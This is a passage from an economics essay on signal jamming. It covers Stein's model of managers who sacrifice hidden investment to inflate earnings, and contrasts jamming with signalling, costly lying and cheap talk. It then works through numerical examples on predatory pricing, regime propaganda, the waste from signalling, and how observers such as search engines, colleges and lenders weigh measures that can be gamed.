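The company pays out all its earnings as a dividend. The manager, who owns stock, collects the dividend, sells a share π of the stock at the market price and plans to keep the rest. In other versions, π is the chance of a takeover that forces the manager to sell, or reflects the company's need to raise money by issuing shares. The manager borrows until:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

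The left side, c′(b), is what the last dollar borrowed costs next year. If it is 1.26, managers give up every hidden investment that returns less than 26 percent, a minimum that economists call the hurdle rate.

On the right side, 1 + r is what the last dollar would cost if managers cared only about the long run. When π is zero, the rest of the formula equals 1 and the hurdle rate is r. Dividing by 1 − π raises the hurdle rate, because the manager doesn't bear the part of the repayment that falls on stock already sold.

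The last bracket is the effect on the share price. The signal weight is α, so another dollar of earnings this year makes investors expect α dollars more in every later year, which raises the company's value by α/r. The manager receives a fraction π of this increase by selling shares.

Investors calculate α the same way employers in Holmstrom's model do when ability drifts, so α is about 0.62 if the lasting and temporary shocks have equal variances.

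Let r be 10 percent and π be 2 percent, and suppose the manager owns the whole company. One more dollar of earnings this year raises the forecast for every later year by 62 cents. At 10 percent, 62 cents a year forever is worth about $6.20, so selling 2 percent of the company at the higher price earns the manager an extra 12 cents, on top of the dollar itself. Next year the manager bears 98 percent of the repayment, which is worth less today because it comes a year later. The manager's gain equals today's value of that share when the repayment on the last dollar is $1.26, so the hurdle rate rises from 10 percent to 26 percent.

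Such a small sale matters because the price reflects all future years, while the repayment comes only once. If α were zero, selling 2 percent would raise the hurdle rate only to 12 percent. The table compares companies where α is 0.62 with companies where it is about 0.095 because temporary shocks have 100 times the variance of lasting ones.

| Share of stock sold soon | Hurdle rate if α = 0.62 | Hurdle rate if α = 0.095 |
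|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% | 12% |
| 2% | 26% | 14% |
| 5% | 52% | 21% |
| 10% | 98% | 34% |

Patient investors don't help. If their discount rate, r, is 5 percent, selling 2 percent of the stock raises the hurdle rate from 5 percent to 34 percent, because a lasting change in earnings is worth twice as much at that discount rate.

Suppose the company would earn $100 million in an average year without manipulation, and each extra million borrowed makes the next dollar cost 2 cents more. With a hurdle rate of 26 percent, it borrows about $8.1 million a year, repays $9.5 million, and reports $98.5 million on average. If it stopped borrowing for a year, it would report only about $90.5 million. Investors would take this for bad luck or a weaker business, lower their forecast for every later year by $5 million, and cut their valuation of the company by $50 million, or about 5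 percent. Yet stopping would be a good investment, because giving up $8.1 million now would save $9.5 million next year.

These figures depend on when the manager sells. Stein concedes in a footnote that the manager's plans are slightly inconsistent. Each year, the manager expects to sell once and keep the rest for good, then sells again the next year. Stein suggests imagining a series of managers instead, and adds that the main results don't depend on this simplification. It doesn't affect the direction of the result, but it does affect the size. A manager who foresees selling 2 percent every year knows that the repayment will lower next year's earnings and therefore the price of next year's sale. This cancels most of the gain, so the hurdle rate is only 12 percent, and α no longer affects it. The formula therefore fits one-off sales best, as when a manager is about to leave or a company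 is about to issue shares.

### Which companies and which investments suffer

When the sale is a one-off, the problem is worse in companies whose current earnings are a good guide to later ones, which is more true of mature companies than of start-ups. A start-up's future may depend on a product it hasn't developed yet, so investors learn little from this year's earnings and managers gain little by raising them. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive.

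For this reason, we can learn little about the incentives in older companies from the fact that unprofitable start-ups can sell shares, which Jensen offered as evidence against short-sighted markets.

A merger can lead managers to give up more investment. Suppose a biotechnology company has an α of 0.095 and often needs to issue shares, so that π is 5 percent. Its hurdle rate in the table is 21 percent. A mature company with plenty of cash buys it, which cuts π to 2 percent. But investors now see mostly the combined earnings, and if they give these a weight of 0.62, the hurdle rate rises to 26 percent. The merger would lower the hurdle rate only if it reduced π further, for example to 1 percent, which would give a rate of 18 percent.

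Stein uses the same reasoning to explain the many corporate breakups of the 1980s. In his model, separating the parts of a company can lead managers to invest better, and investors pay more because they expect this. Observers often said that investors valued the parts of a company more than the whole, and in the model they could do so without making a mistake.

Stein's example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that set up a venture capital subsidiary in 1980. By the end of 1984, the subsidiary had put more than $28 million into over a dozen high-technology firms. Accounting rules let Analog record these stakes at cost, so the firms' continuing losses didn't reduce its reported earnings. In 1985 the rules changed, and the new "venture expenses" averaged 18 percent of profits over the next three years. New investments by the subsidiary fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in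 1986. But Analog's own research spending kept growing, even relative to sales. The accounting change seems to have affected where the company did its research, but the case doesn't show that the company did less research.

Investors allow for spending they can see, so managers are less likely to cut a new factory than hidden spending such as looking after clients. Low prices can be a hidden investment too. If switching suppliers is inconvenient, a company can charge less now to win customers who will stay for years. A manager worried about this year's earnings sets the price too high. Managers can also set prices too low. A monopolist that makes durable goods should keep its price up during a brief fall in demand, but its manager may cut the price to keep profits steady. Outsiders can't recognize either mistake unless they know as much about demand as the manager does.

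Company accounts are a poor test of the theory because they are most reliable for investment in plant and equipment, which managers have the least reason to cut. If a company raises prices it had kept low to win customers, its accounts show higher profit margins and no fall in investment. A study that finds steady capital spending therefore can't rule out that managers are giving up investment in this way.

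### What share prices reveal about investment

Share prices provide another test of the theory. McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, examined 658 announcements of company-wide capital budgets between 1975 and 1981. When industrial companies announced increases, their shares returned an average of 1.21 percent over two days, compared with 0.19 percent in an ordinary two-day period. When they announced cuts, the shares lost 1.52 percent.

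Public utilities' share prices did not react significantly either way. McConnell and Muscarella had predicted this, because regulators set utilities' prices so that new investment should earn only the return investors require. McConnell and Muscarella concluded that the evidence fits managers who try to maximize their company's market value. Jensen cites the study as evidence that the stock market values long-term investment. According to Stein, Jensen also inferred that rational managers have no reason to hold back investment to please the market.

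The model predicts that the share price will rise when managers announce a project, so such a rise isn't evidence against it. Investors learn from the announcement that the project has passed the managers' hurdle. If the hurdle is 10 percent, the project may be worth no more than it costs. If the hurdle is 26 percent, each dollar invested will bring in at least $1.26 next year, worth about $1.15 today. Accepting a project is therefore better news when managers reject more good ones.

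The announcements are also weak evidence for either side because they concern spending that investors can see, and managers have little reason to hold down spending they are about to announce. Of the 547 announcements by industrial companies, only eight were mainly about research and development, and none covered anything like client service or pricing.

Industrial firms that announced larger budgets for exploration and development, mostly for oil and gas, were an exception, and their shares lost 0.55 percent. This fits Jensen's view that managers with too much cash spend it badly, since oil companies were then rich in cash and short of good projects. *An empirical investigation of capital expenditure announcements*, a later study by Shenoy and Vafeas, confirmed the main pattern but found only weak support for Jensen's explanation.

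### Whether pressure from investors helps or harms

In Stein's model, pressure to maintain the share price does only harm. Cash reserves help because they let a company invest without issuing shares. Stein compares these reserves to takeover defenses.

Jensen thinks such reserves are often the problem. Managers gain power from running larger companies, and their pay tends to rise with sales. If they have more cash than good projects, they may spend the surplus on projects that lose money. Jensen calls this surplus free cash flow. Dividends reduce it, but managers can cut them later. Debt is a firmer commitment because lenders can take the company to court if it doesn't pay. If managers still waste money, another company can buy theirs and replace them.

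This theory accounts for several things that Stein's does not. Buyers in hostile takeovers were paying about 50 percent above the market price. Share prices also tended to rise when companies committed to paying out cash and to fall when they raised it. Jensen collected 32 estimates of such price changes and found that all but three fitted the theory. When companies exchanged debt for their own shares, the share price rose by an average of 21.9 percent over two days.

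These price rises pose a difficulty for Stein's model, in which investors correctly anticipate hidden cuts. If the price rises when a company takes on debt, investors must expect the benefits of the debt to outweigh the harm from any cuts, at least in that company. The evidence isn't conclusive, since interest payments reduce taxes and taking on debt may also signal that a company is in good health. Jensen says that debt is most useful in companies with large cash flows and few prospects for growth, and less useful in fast-growing ones, so the evidence doesn't apply equally to all companies.

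Jensen's theory doesn't explain why a well-informed manager who cares about the share price would sacrifice a good investment. It also assumes that pressure from investors mostly eliminates bad investments, which, as Stein points out, requires investors to know a lot about what managers are doing. Steven Kaplan found that companies cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts, in which the buyers pay mainly with borrowed money. Jensen's followers can say that the companies stopped wasting money, and Stein can say that some of what they cut was worth having. The accounts alone can't show who is right, because that depends on what the abandoned investments would have earned.

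The two theories conflict most over mature companies with plenty of cash. These companies have the most money to waste, but their earnings are also informative, so managers gain more by inflating them. Such a company could be building a useless head office while neglecting its customers, and pressure from investors might stop the building but worsen the neglect. Stein cites work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole that allows for both problems and concludes that managers should own stock and face some risk of takeover, though companies may also need some protection from it.

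Managers mostly side with Stein. In a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies, the Americans ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives, while the Japanese, who faced little threat of takeover, ranked it last. The survey shows that American managers cared about the share price, but not that they gave up good investments for it. Jensen would expect managers to complain about discipline either way.

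Other theories reach similar conclusions without hidden manipulation. In *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig 2026), shareholders run the company and everyone is rational, but share prices overreact to information. Owners who expect to sell at an inflated price invest too much at first, then close worthwhile businesses when investors become too pessimistic. Giving shareholders more power can make the economy worse off. Hellwig mistakenly groups Stein's paper with explanations based on psychological bias, although the managers and investors in Stein's model are rational. The two models also predict different errors, since Stein's managers never invest too much.

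American companies reported twice a year for 15 years before quarterly reports became mandatory in 1970. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes to let them choose either schedule. According to CCMR's *Comment Letter Re. SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal* (2026), one of the SEC's arguments is that quarterly reports lead managers to favor short-term results over capital spending and research. Four Wharton business school professors argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

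Stein's reasoning only partly supports the proposal to report earnings every six months instead of every three. Managers would have half as many occasions to inflate earnings. But luck averages out more over six months, so investors would put more weight on each report, which would give managers more reason to inflate it.

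## How signal jamming differs from signalling, lying and cheap talk

Signal jamming doesn't require the agent to know its own type. Holmstrom's managers don't know how able they are, and Stein's can't tell lasting earnings from luck, yet both manipulate. In signalling, an older idea, the agent knows its type and openly does something costly to prove it.

Michael Spence introduced signalling in 1973 with a model of education, and Rasmusen's textbook gives a version with numbers. Half of all workers produce 2 and half produce 5.5, and only the workers know which group they belong to. They can take a course that teaches them nothing useful. It costs the less able workers 4 but costs the able ones, who find it easier, only about 1.5. If employers pay 5.5 to people who took the course and 2 to everyone else, an able worker who takes it ends up with about 4, which is better than 2. A less able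 worker would end up with only 1.5, so they don't take it. Employers can therefore tell the two groups apart.

In the signalling model, nobody would take the course if employers couldn't see who had taken it, whereas agents in the basic signal-jamming model manipulate only because observers can't see them do it.

Signalling and jamming also differ in their costs. The course has to cost able workers less, or everyone would take it. In the basic jamming model, manipulation costs every type the same, so observers can't infer from the amount who is better.

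| | Does the agent know its type? | What does the observer see? | What does the action cost? | What does the observer learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Yes | The action | Less for better types | The type |
| Basic signal jamming | Not necessarily | Only the result | The same for every type | Nothing |
| Costly lying | Yes | A claim | More for bigger lies | The type, except near the top |
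| Cheap talk | Yes | A claim | Nothing | A rough range, or nothing |

In the economist Navin Kartik's model of costly lying, the speaker knows the truth and faces a larger penalty for a bigger exaggeration. Everyone exaggerates and listeners correct for it, except at the top of the scale, where speakers with the most favourable information all make the same claim because no stronger one is available. Reference letters fit this model in some ways better than they fit basic signal jamming, since the writer usually knows the student and there are only so many superlatives.

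In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed in 1982, making a claim takes no effort and carries no penalty. Claims can still be informative if the two sides want similar things. Suppose the type is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 10 points too high. At best, the listener learns whether the type is above or below 30. If the speaker wants it to be 25 or more points too high, the listener learns nothing. Agents in signal-jamming models want to push the estimate as far as they can in one direction, whatever the truth is, so their claims alone would tell the listener nothing.

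Goodhart's law is broader than any of these models. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The law applies whether the manipulation is hidden or open, expected or unexpected. Basic signal jamming is an exception, because the signal stays as accurate as before and only the agents' behavior gets worse.

### Making a rival's market look poor

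Economists had often explained predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts prices to drive out a rival, as a way for the firm to look tough or efficient. In Fudenberg and Tirole's (1986) model, everyone already knows what the established firm is like, but the newcomer is unsure about its own prospects and judges them by its current profit. The established firm secretly cuts prices, which lowers that profit and makes the market look poor.

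For example, suppose the newcomer's prospects and luck have the same averages and variances as type and noise in the running example, so its estimate averages 50. The newcomer leaves if the estimate falls below 42, which happens about 19 percent of the time. Suppose also that the established firm's best choice is a secret price cut that costs the newcomer 5. If the newcomer doesn't expect the cut, the chance that it leaves rises to 33 percent. If it expects the cut, it adds the 5 back before judging its prospects, and the chance stays at 19 percent.

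So exit is no more likely when the rival expects the price cut and can correct for it. Kyriazis and Lou (2025) point out in *(In)Effectiveness of Signal Jamming in Regime-Change Games* that the observer can reverse the distortion in both this model and Holmstrom's because the agent has no private information about the type. But the established firm has to keep cutting its price, because if it charged normal prices while the newcomer still added 5, the market would look better than it is and the chance of exit would fall to 9 percent. The price cut can also keep rivals out, since a company that foresees a poor first year may decide not to enter.

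The answer changes if the established firm knows how good the market is. Rasmusen (1997), in *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing*, imagines someone who starts selling neckties in different lengths and discovers that many people want them. The seller now worries mainly that a bigger company will notice.

Suppose running a business costs 10 a year. In a large market, two firms would each take in 14 and make a profit. In a small market, they would each take in 8 and lose money. A single firm would take in 28 in a large market or 16 in a small one. If a single seller in a large market behaves normally, it makes a profit of 18 in the first year, but a rival sees this and enters, so the seller makes only 4 in the second. If the seller instead holds first-year revenue down to 16, as if the market were small, the rival stays out and the seller makes 6 and then 18, which is 2 more in total.

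The rival knows that sellers do this, but it sees revenue of 16 whether the market is large or small, so it cannot use revenue to tell them apart. If more than two thirds of markets are small, entering loses money on average, and the rival stays out of every market, including the large ones it would otherwise have entered.

The same model can also produce signalling. If small markets are less common and having the market to oneself is very valuable, a seller in a small market may cut its revenue further, to a level that Rasmusen assumes is possible only there. Revenue that low proves to the rival that the market is small.

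Price cuts can also deter a rival by spoiling its market research. In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan give the example of a newcomer deciding whether to build a $30,000 plant, which would earn $50,000 if demand is high and $10,000 if it is low. The chance of high demand is 30 percent, so expected earnings are $22,000, less than the plant costs. A $5,000 trial in one area is still worthwhile, because it gives the newcomer a 30 percent chance of discovering a $20,000 profit. But if the established firm slashes its prices in the trial area, the newcomer can't tell how its product would sell in normal conditions, so it stays out even if it knows what the other firm is doing.

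Bolton and colleagues apply this reasoning to the American coffee market. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger brand in a few eastern cities, where General Foods' Maxwell House dominated the market. General Foods responded by selling Maxwell House below its average variable cost in the test cities, at times for less than the price of the unroasted beans. Procter & Gamble took eight years to complete its expansion into the East. Economists who had testified for the Federal Trade Commission blamed the delay partly on the distorted tests, though a long price war would discourage most companies anyway. The commission dismissed the case in 1984 because it considered the market national, and General Foods had only 24 percent of it.

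Procter & Gamble could see these price cuts, so the case doesn't fit the definition of signal jamming as hidden manipulation. Bolton and colleagues, however, reserve the term for open price cuts and call secret ones "test market" predation, which they say works by misleading the rival. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a rival that expects the secret cuts isn't misled.

Real rivals may not correct for jamming this precisely. In *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, a laboratory experiment on market entry, more patient incumbents jammed more, as the theory predicts. But entrants mistakenly stayed out even when the incumbent hadn't jammed.

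### A regime that expects a revolt

A government that manipulates the news before a possible revolt is harder to classify, because it knows its type (here, its strength) as Spence's workers do, but hides its actions as Stein's managers do. The manipulation is signal jamming if citizens expect it, and ordinary deception if they take the news at face value, as they do in *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025). Real citizens don't always believe official news. In Belarus in 2020, an official election result of over 80 percent for Alexander Lukashenko was so implausible that it set off mass protests.

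Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2011) shows that propaganda can keep a regime in power even when citizens are rational and expect it. Regimes of different strengths manipulate by different amounts, so citizens don't know how much to discount what they hear. Propaganda would have no effect if every regime manipulated by the same amount, or if citizens could fully pool their information.

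Kyriazis and Lou work out when manipulation helps. In their model, each citizen receives a noisy private report of the regime's strength and decides whether to attack. Attacking has a cost and benefits a citizen only if the regime falls. The regime wants to survive and to keep the attack small, and it can secretly inflate everyone's reports at a constant cost per unit.

For example, suppose a regime's strength is the share of citizens whose attack it can withstand. Reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, and inflating them by one point hurts the regime as much as an attack by another 3.5 percent of citizens. The table gives the strength a regime needs to survive. The cost of attacking is a percentage of what an attacker gains if the regime falls.

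| Cost of attacking | Strength needed without manipulation | With manipulation | With manipulation and a standard deviation of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| 40% | 60% | 58% | 14% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

When citizens have little to lose by attacking, they attack even regimes that look strong. Only regimes with a strength of about 92 percent or more manipulate, and they do so only to reduce unrest, since they would have survived anyway. A regime with a strength of 89 percent would have to inflate its reports too much for manipulation to be worthwhile, so it falls, as it would have without the option to manipulate.

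When citizens have a lot to lose by attacking, they attack only regimes that look very weak. Regimes strong enough to survive already look too strong to gain much from manipulation, so they don't manipulate. When citizens have a moderate amount to lose, some regimes survive only because they manipulate.

Kyriazis and Lou prove that this pattern holds whenever each unit of manipulation costs the same. They also prove that manipulation becomes fully effective as reports become perfectly precise, so that only regimes that would collapse without any attack still fall. Better information surprisingly fails to help citizens because, as Edmond explains, precise reports are nearly identical. A small exaggeration can therefore raise almost all of them high enough to deter citizens from attacking.

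The outcome is less clear if the first unit of manipulation costs almost nothing, as in Stein's model. In April 2025, Kyriazis and Lou said they had proved that manipulation then always helps the regime, but by July they listed this only as a conjecture.

### How much each kind of model wastes

Signalling is costly even when it works. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, measure the waste as a share of the surplus, meaning what the agent would gain if it could prove its type for free. When both elasticities below are constant, the share is the same for every type:

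waste share = β / (β + σ)

The benefit elasticity, β, is the percentage by which the reward rises when observers' estimate of the agent's type rises by 1 percent. The strain elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when the agent's true type is 1 percent higher.

In the textbook case, the reward equals the estimated type and the cost is the signal divided by the true type. Both elasticities are then 1, so signalling wastes half the surplus. For example, a student of type 4 chooses a signal of 8, which costs 2 and earns 4. A student of type 6 chooses 18, which costs 3 and earns 6. If the type 4 student also chose 18, the signal would cost 4.5 and earn 6, leaving 1.5 instead of 2.

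Suppose the test becomes twice as hard, so every level of the signal costs twice as much. Each student then chooses half the level and bears the same total cost as before. Frankel and Kartik prove that the total cost stays the same for any change in difficulty, provided that the cost is the difficulty of the signal multiplied by a factor that depends only on the type. In the one-period jamming model, by contrast, doubling the cost parameter k cuts manipulation from 8 to 4 and the waste from 3.2 to 1.6.

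In signalling, a strong student has to put in enough effort to deter weaker ones from copying the signal, so when each unit of the signal takes less effort, the student must produce more units. Manipulation in the jamming model doesn't separate strong agents from weak ones, so agents do less of it when it takes more effort.

Signalling is less wasteful if a test is redesigned to give able students a bigger advantage. In the textbook case, raising σ, the measure of that advantage, from 1 to 3 cuts the waste from half the surplus to a quarter. Waste rises with the number of candidates competing for a single prize. If types are spread evenly and σ is 1, two candidates waste half the surplus and ten waste 90 percent.

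Some of this waste may be worthwhile, because signalling gives employers information they can use. Frankel and Kartik consider employers who invest more in workers they believe are able. If β and σ are both 2, signalling still wastes half the surplus, but it is better than having no signals if the standard deviation of ability is larger than its average. The 3.2 that agents spend in the jamming model produces no information.

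Frankel and Kartik warn that test difficulty could matter after all if students also differ in how good they are at taking tests, a problem they studied in earlier work on manipulated data.

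## When agents differ in how well they can game

Two students of equal ability can get different test scores because one has a better coach. If observers can't see who is better at gaming, they can no longer subtract the right amount from each signal.

In the one-period model, every agent found manipulation equally difficult and added 8. Suppose instead that half the agents have high gaming ability, meaning they can raise their signal easily, and half have low gaming ability. If k is 0.067 for the skilled half and 0.2 for the rest, and the signal weight stays at 0.8, the skilled agents add 12 and the others add 4. The average is still 8, so observers who subtract 8 are right on average, but they overestimate skilled agents and underestimate the others by 3.2 points each. Luck aside, a signal of 62 could come from an agent of type 50 who added 12 or from an agent of type 58 who added 4.

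Skilled agents now end up with 48.4 and the others with 45.2, compared with 46.8 for everyone when all agents added 8. The signal is also less reliable, so observers give it less weight, which reduces manipulation. If observers use a formula with a fixed weight, that weight settles at about 0.72, and the average squared error rises from 20 to 27.6.

### From biased supervisors to muddled signals

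An early version of this idea concerns bosses who have favorites. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, describe a supervisor who reports on a worker's performance and cares about the worker's pay, either because they like the worker or because they don't. The company doesn't know which. It compares the report with its own rough observation and fines the supervisor for the gap. The supervisor's best choice is:

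bias = preference × effect of the report on pay / size of the penalty

Suppose a supervisor values an extra dollar for the worker as much as 20 cents of their own money, each point in the report adds $100 to the worker's pay, and the penalty parameter is 10. The supervisor then adds 2 points. A supervisor who dislikes the worker equally strongly takes off 2 points. Likes and dislikes cancel out on average, so the company has no average bias to subtract, but individual reports are still wrong. If each point adds $200 to pay instead, the bias doubles, so tying pay more strongly to the reports makes them less accurate.

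Prendergast and Topel find that companies should often respond by giving too little weight to supervisors' reports and too much to seniority, which nobody can fake. They cite a traditional rule among managers to keep appraisals separate from merit pay, and a study of Navy supervisors who adjusted ratings to get the outcomes they wanted. But supervisors enjoy this power, so a company may prefer to leave it in place if it can charge them for it, for example by paying them less.

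Fischer and Verrecchia applied similar reasoning to company reports in 2000. In their model, which Nguyen (2015) sets out in *Reporting Bias*, investors don't know how much a manager gains from a higher share price. An unusually eager manager inflates earnings as much as one who finds it unusually easy, so the figures in the example above fit this case too. Investors who know the manager's aims can subtract the bias exactly, as in Stein's model, but otherwise the share price responds less to reported earnings.

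When k differs between agents, making manipulation harder also makes the signal more informative. Doubling k for every agent shrinks the differences in how much they add, which in the example cuts the squared error from 27.6 to about 22.3. When all agents had the same k, doubling it reduced manipulation but left the signal exactly as informative as before.

If investors are unsure whether a manager wants the price to go up or down, managers can even gain on average from being able to bias their reports. This can happen when some managers are about to sell shares and others are about to buy. Investors then correct only slightly for bias, so each manager can move the price in the direction they want.

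*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies the problem more generally. It defines an agent's natural action as what the agent would do if nobody were judging. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about agents' gaming ability and less about their natural actions. A test that decides who gets a scholarship may therefore reveal more about coaching, and less about ability, than the same test taken for practice.

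### Re-estimating the weight or fixing it in advance

An observer who knows about gaming can still choose how much to rely on the signal. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze this choice with a simple equation:

action = natural action + m × β × gaming ability

For example, a search engine ranks websites partly by their text. It wants to know each site's type, which is the natural action, or how relevant the site would look if its owner ignored the rankings. The action is the signal, β is the signal weight, and gaming ability is the owner's skill at making the site look more relevant than it is. The number m is larger when rankings matter more or when sites are easier to manipulate. The model contains no luck, so only differences in gaming can hide the type.

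If all owners have the same gaming ability, they still manipulate, but the search engine can subtract the same amount from every site, as in the one-period model, and recover each site's relevance exactly.

Now suppose that relevance and gaming ability each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, and that m is 1. If the search engine subtracts the average amount of manipulation, its average squared error is:

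squared error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The term (1 − β)² is the error from responding too little to real differences in relevance, and β⁴ comes from differences in gaming. The estimate multiplies those differences by β twice, because a higher weight makes owners game more and also makes the search engine respond more to their gaming.

A search engine that ignores this would set β to 1, the best weight when nobody is gaming. Its squared error would then be 1, the same as if it ignored the websites' text altogether. When it studies the new data, it finds that 0.5 would fit better. But once it uses 0.5, owners game less and the best weight rises to 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61, 0.73 and so on, until the weight settles at about 0.68. At that point the weight in use is also the best one for the resulting data, and the squared error is 0.32.

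The search engine can reduce the error to 0.29 by fixing a weight of 0.59 in advance. The table shows why. "Error from gaming" is the error that would remain if the search engine chose the best weight for the data after seeing them.

| Signal weight | Error from gaming | Extra error from using the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
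| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At 0.68, the search engine is using the best weight for its data, so it loses almost nothing by lowering the weight slightly. But even a slightly lower weight reduces gaming, and the resulting improvement in the data outweighs the small loss from underusing them.

When all agents were equally good at gaming, committing to a lower weight saved them effort but made estimates less accurate. In this example, where site owners differ in that ability, the same commitment cuts the average owner's spending on manipulation by about a quarter and also helps the search engine rank sites more accurately.

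### Why observers find it hard to keep to the lower weight

Once owners have built their sites expecting a weight of 0.59, the best weight on the data is 0.74. If the search engine secretly switched to 0.74, its error would fall to 0.26. But owners who expect the switch will game more from the start, and the weight will drift back to 0.68.

A dominant search engine could resist this temptation, because it bears the consequences when owners start gaming more. Competing observers have less reason to. If 100 similar colleges all give test scores a weight of 0.59, applicants prepare for all of them together, so hardly any applicant studies differently when one college raises its weight to 0.74. That college cuts its error from 0.29 to 0.26. Every other college can do the same, and if they all do, each ends up with a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32, up from 0.29. Frankel and Kartik make the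 same argument about banks that use credit scores, and suggest that a government rule or an agreement among the observers could keep the weight down.

Revealing agents' actions to more observers can also leave the existing observers with worse information, as Frankel and Kartik show in *Muddled Information*. In the numerical example, a second observer as important as the first doubles the stakes, so m rises to 2. If both keep re-estimating, the weight settles at 0.5 and each has an error of 0.50 instead of 0.32. An employer who starts to check job applicants' credit scores may therefore make those scores less useful to banks.

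Commitment reduces manipulation but doesn't end it, because putting even a little weight on the signal makes the estimate more accurate. A weight of 0.1 lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.81, of which gaming contributes only 0.0001. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always above zero. When gaming ability and type are uncorrelated, it is also at least about 79 percent of the weight that re-estimation leads to, so commitment cuts manipulation by at most about a fifth. In the example, the cut is 14 percent.

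The observer's error depends on whether the agents who are better at gaming are also higher quality. On a sales platform, sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If the correlation between quality and gaming ability is −0.5, an observer who keeps re-estimating has an error of 0.53. But well-prepared students may also have the best coaches. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is only 0.15, because gaming then tends to exaggerate real differences instead of hiding them.

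Some observers care about gaming ability itself. A college may want students who know how to prepare for an exam, since those students will have to take more exams. With m = 1 and no correlation, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the college is looking for, the college should commit to a higher weight than re-estimation would give. A company that wants more work from its employees may also prefer a higher weight, for the reasons Holmstrom gave.

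### Combining several measures into a score

An observer who can't commit to a rule may still benefit from seeing less. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) considers a company that combines several measures into one score and passes only the score to a lender, roughly as the American company FICO does with credit scores. The scoring company commits to a formula, but the lender can use the score however it likes.

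For example, suppose creditworthiness has a variance of 1 and the company has two measures of it. The length of a person's credit history can't be faked, but it measures creditworthiness with an error variance of 1. Low use of available credit would be a perfect measure if nobody gamed it, but some people are better than others at spreading their spending across several cards, and this ability has a variance of 1.

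| What the lender can do | Weight on credit history | Weight on card use | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| See both measures | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.205 |
| See only the score | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.193 |
| Commit to a lending rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 |

The best score gives card use less weight than it deserves, which discourages people from gaming it, and gives credit history more than it deserves. If the lender could see both card use and credit history after people had responded to this score, it would want weights of 0.18 and 0.65. But it can't tell whether a given score came from a long history and high card use or from a short history and low card use, so it can't undo the weights. The extra weight on credit history keeps the score right on average. If the company only lowered the weight on card use, the lender would notice that the score understated differences between people, and would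 respond to it more strongly.

In this example the score achieves about 70 percent of what full commitment would. Ball proves that when there are several measures and gaming ability varies, a score almost always improves on showing the lender everything, but the gain can be tiny. In Ball's own example, which has two equally precise measures and gaming ability that varies twice as much on one as on the other, the gain is less than 1 percent of the squared error.

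The method also requires that the lender not see the individual measures. Ball leaves open whether competing scoring companies could sustain the method, and whether keeping the formula secret would help. Secrecy might discourage everyone from gaming, but it might also make things worse if people have different beliefs about the formula, since they would then have another reason to game by different amounts.

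### Noise, grouping and stricter standards

Adding noise to a signal lowers its weight without requiring commitment, but it can increase the error. In Frankel and Kartik's example, random noise with a variance of about 0.35 would lower the weight from 0.68 to 0.59. Owners would game exactly as much as they do under commitment, but the error would be 0.41 rather than the 0.29 under commitment, which is worse than doing nothing. Ball proves that random scores don't help if agents care only about the average decision and the score is linear in the measures. Agents who dislike risk, however, might game less when the formula is unpredictable.

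Randomness can help in other settings. In an example from *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), students differ in their natural test score and in whether they like football, and any student can fake a different score with the same effort. In one version, the college can do no better than an ordinary test. In another, it does best by asking students about themselves, basing its admission rules on their answers, and randomizing its requests for scores. The college must commit to this whole procedure in advance, including decisions it may later regret.

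Grouping results loses detail but reduces gaming, at least among people far from the dividing line. It can beat any fixed weight when gaming abilities differ enough. Ball gives an extreme example in which the observer accepts only two exact values of a measure and punishes everyone else. If the two values are very far apart, people choose between them based almost entirely on their natural level, so the observer learns only whether someone is above or below average. If natural levels follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the squared error is about 0.36, compared with 0.46 for the best committed weight when m is 2. Ball considers this arrangement unrealistic, partly because people would need perfect control over the measure and a lot of resources to reach either value.

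A stricter pass mark can work better when people can choose between gaming a test and really improving. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that improvement takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise scores further. Suppose the pass mark is 70, gaming adds up to 10 points and studying adds up to 20. A student who would otherwise get 62 can pass by gaming the test. If the mark rises to 75, that student has to study. They find that a company that expects gaming sets stricter standards for a similar reason, even if it cares only about choosing the right people. However, raising the mark to 75 also means that a qualified student who would have passed with 72 has to study or game the test.

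### Checking the type directly

Direct checks reduce the reward for gaming, as audits did in the one-period model, and also give the observer better information. Suppose the search engine in the example has experts examine half of all websites, chosen at random, and they judge relevance exactly. Manipulation then earns owners half as much. The weight the engine puts on the text of unexamined sites rises to 0.85 because that text is more reliable, and the error on those sites falls from 0.32 to 0.15. The error across all sites is about 0.08.

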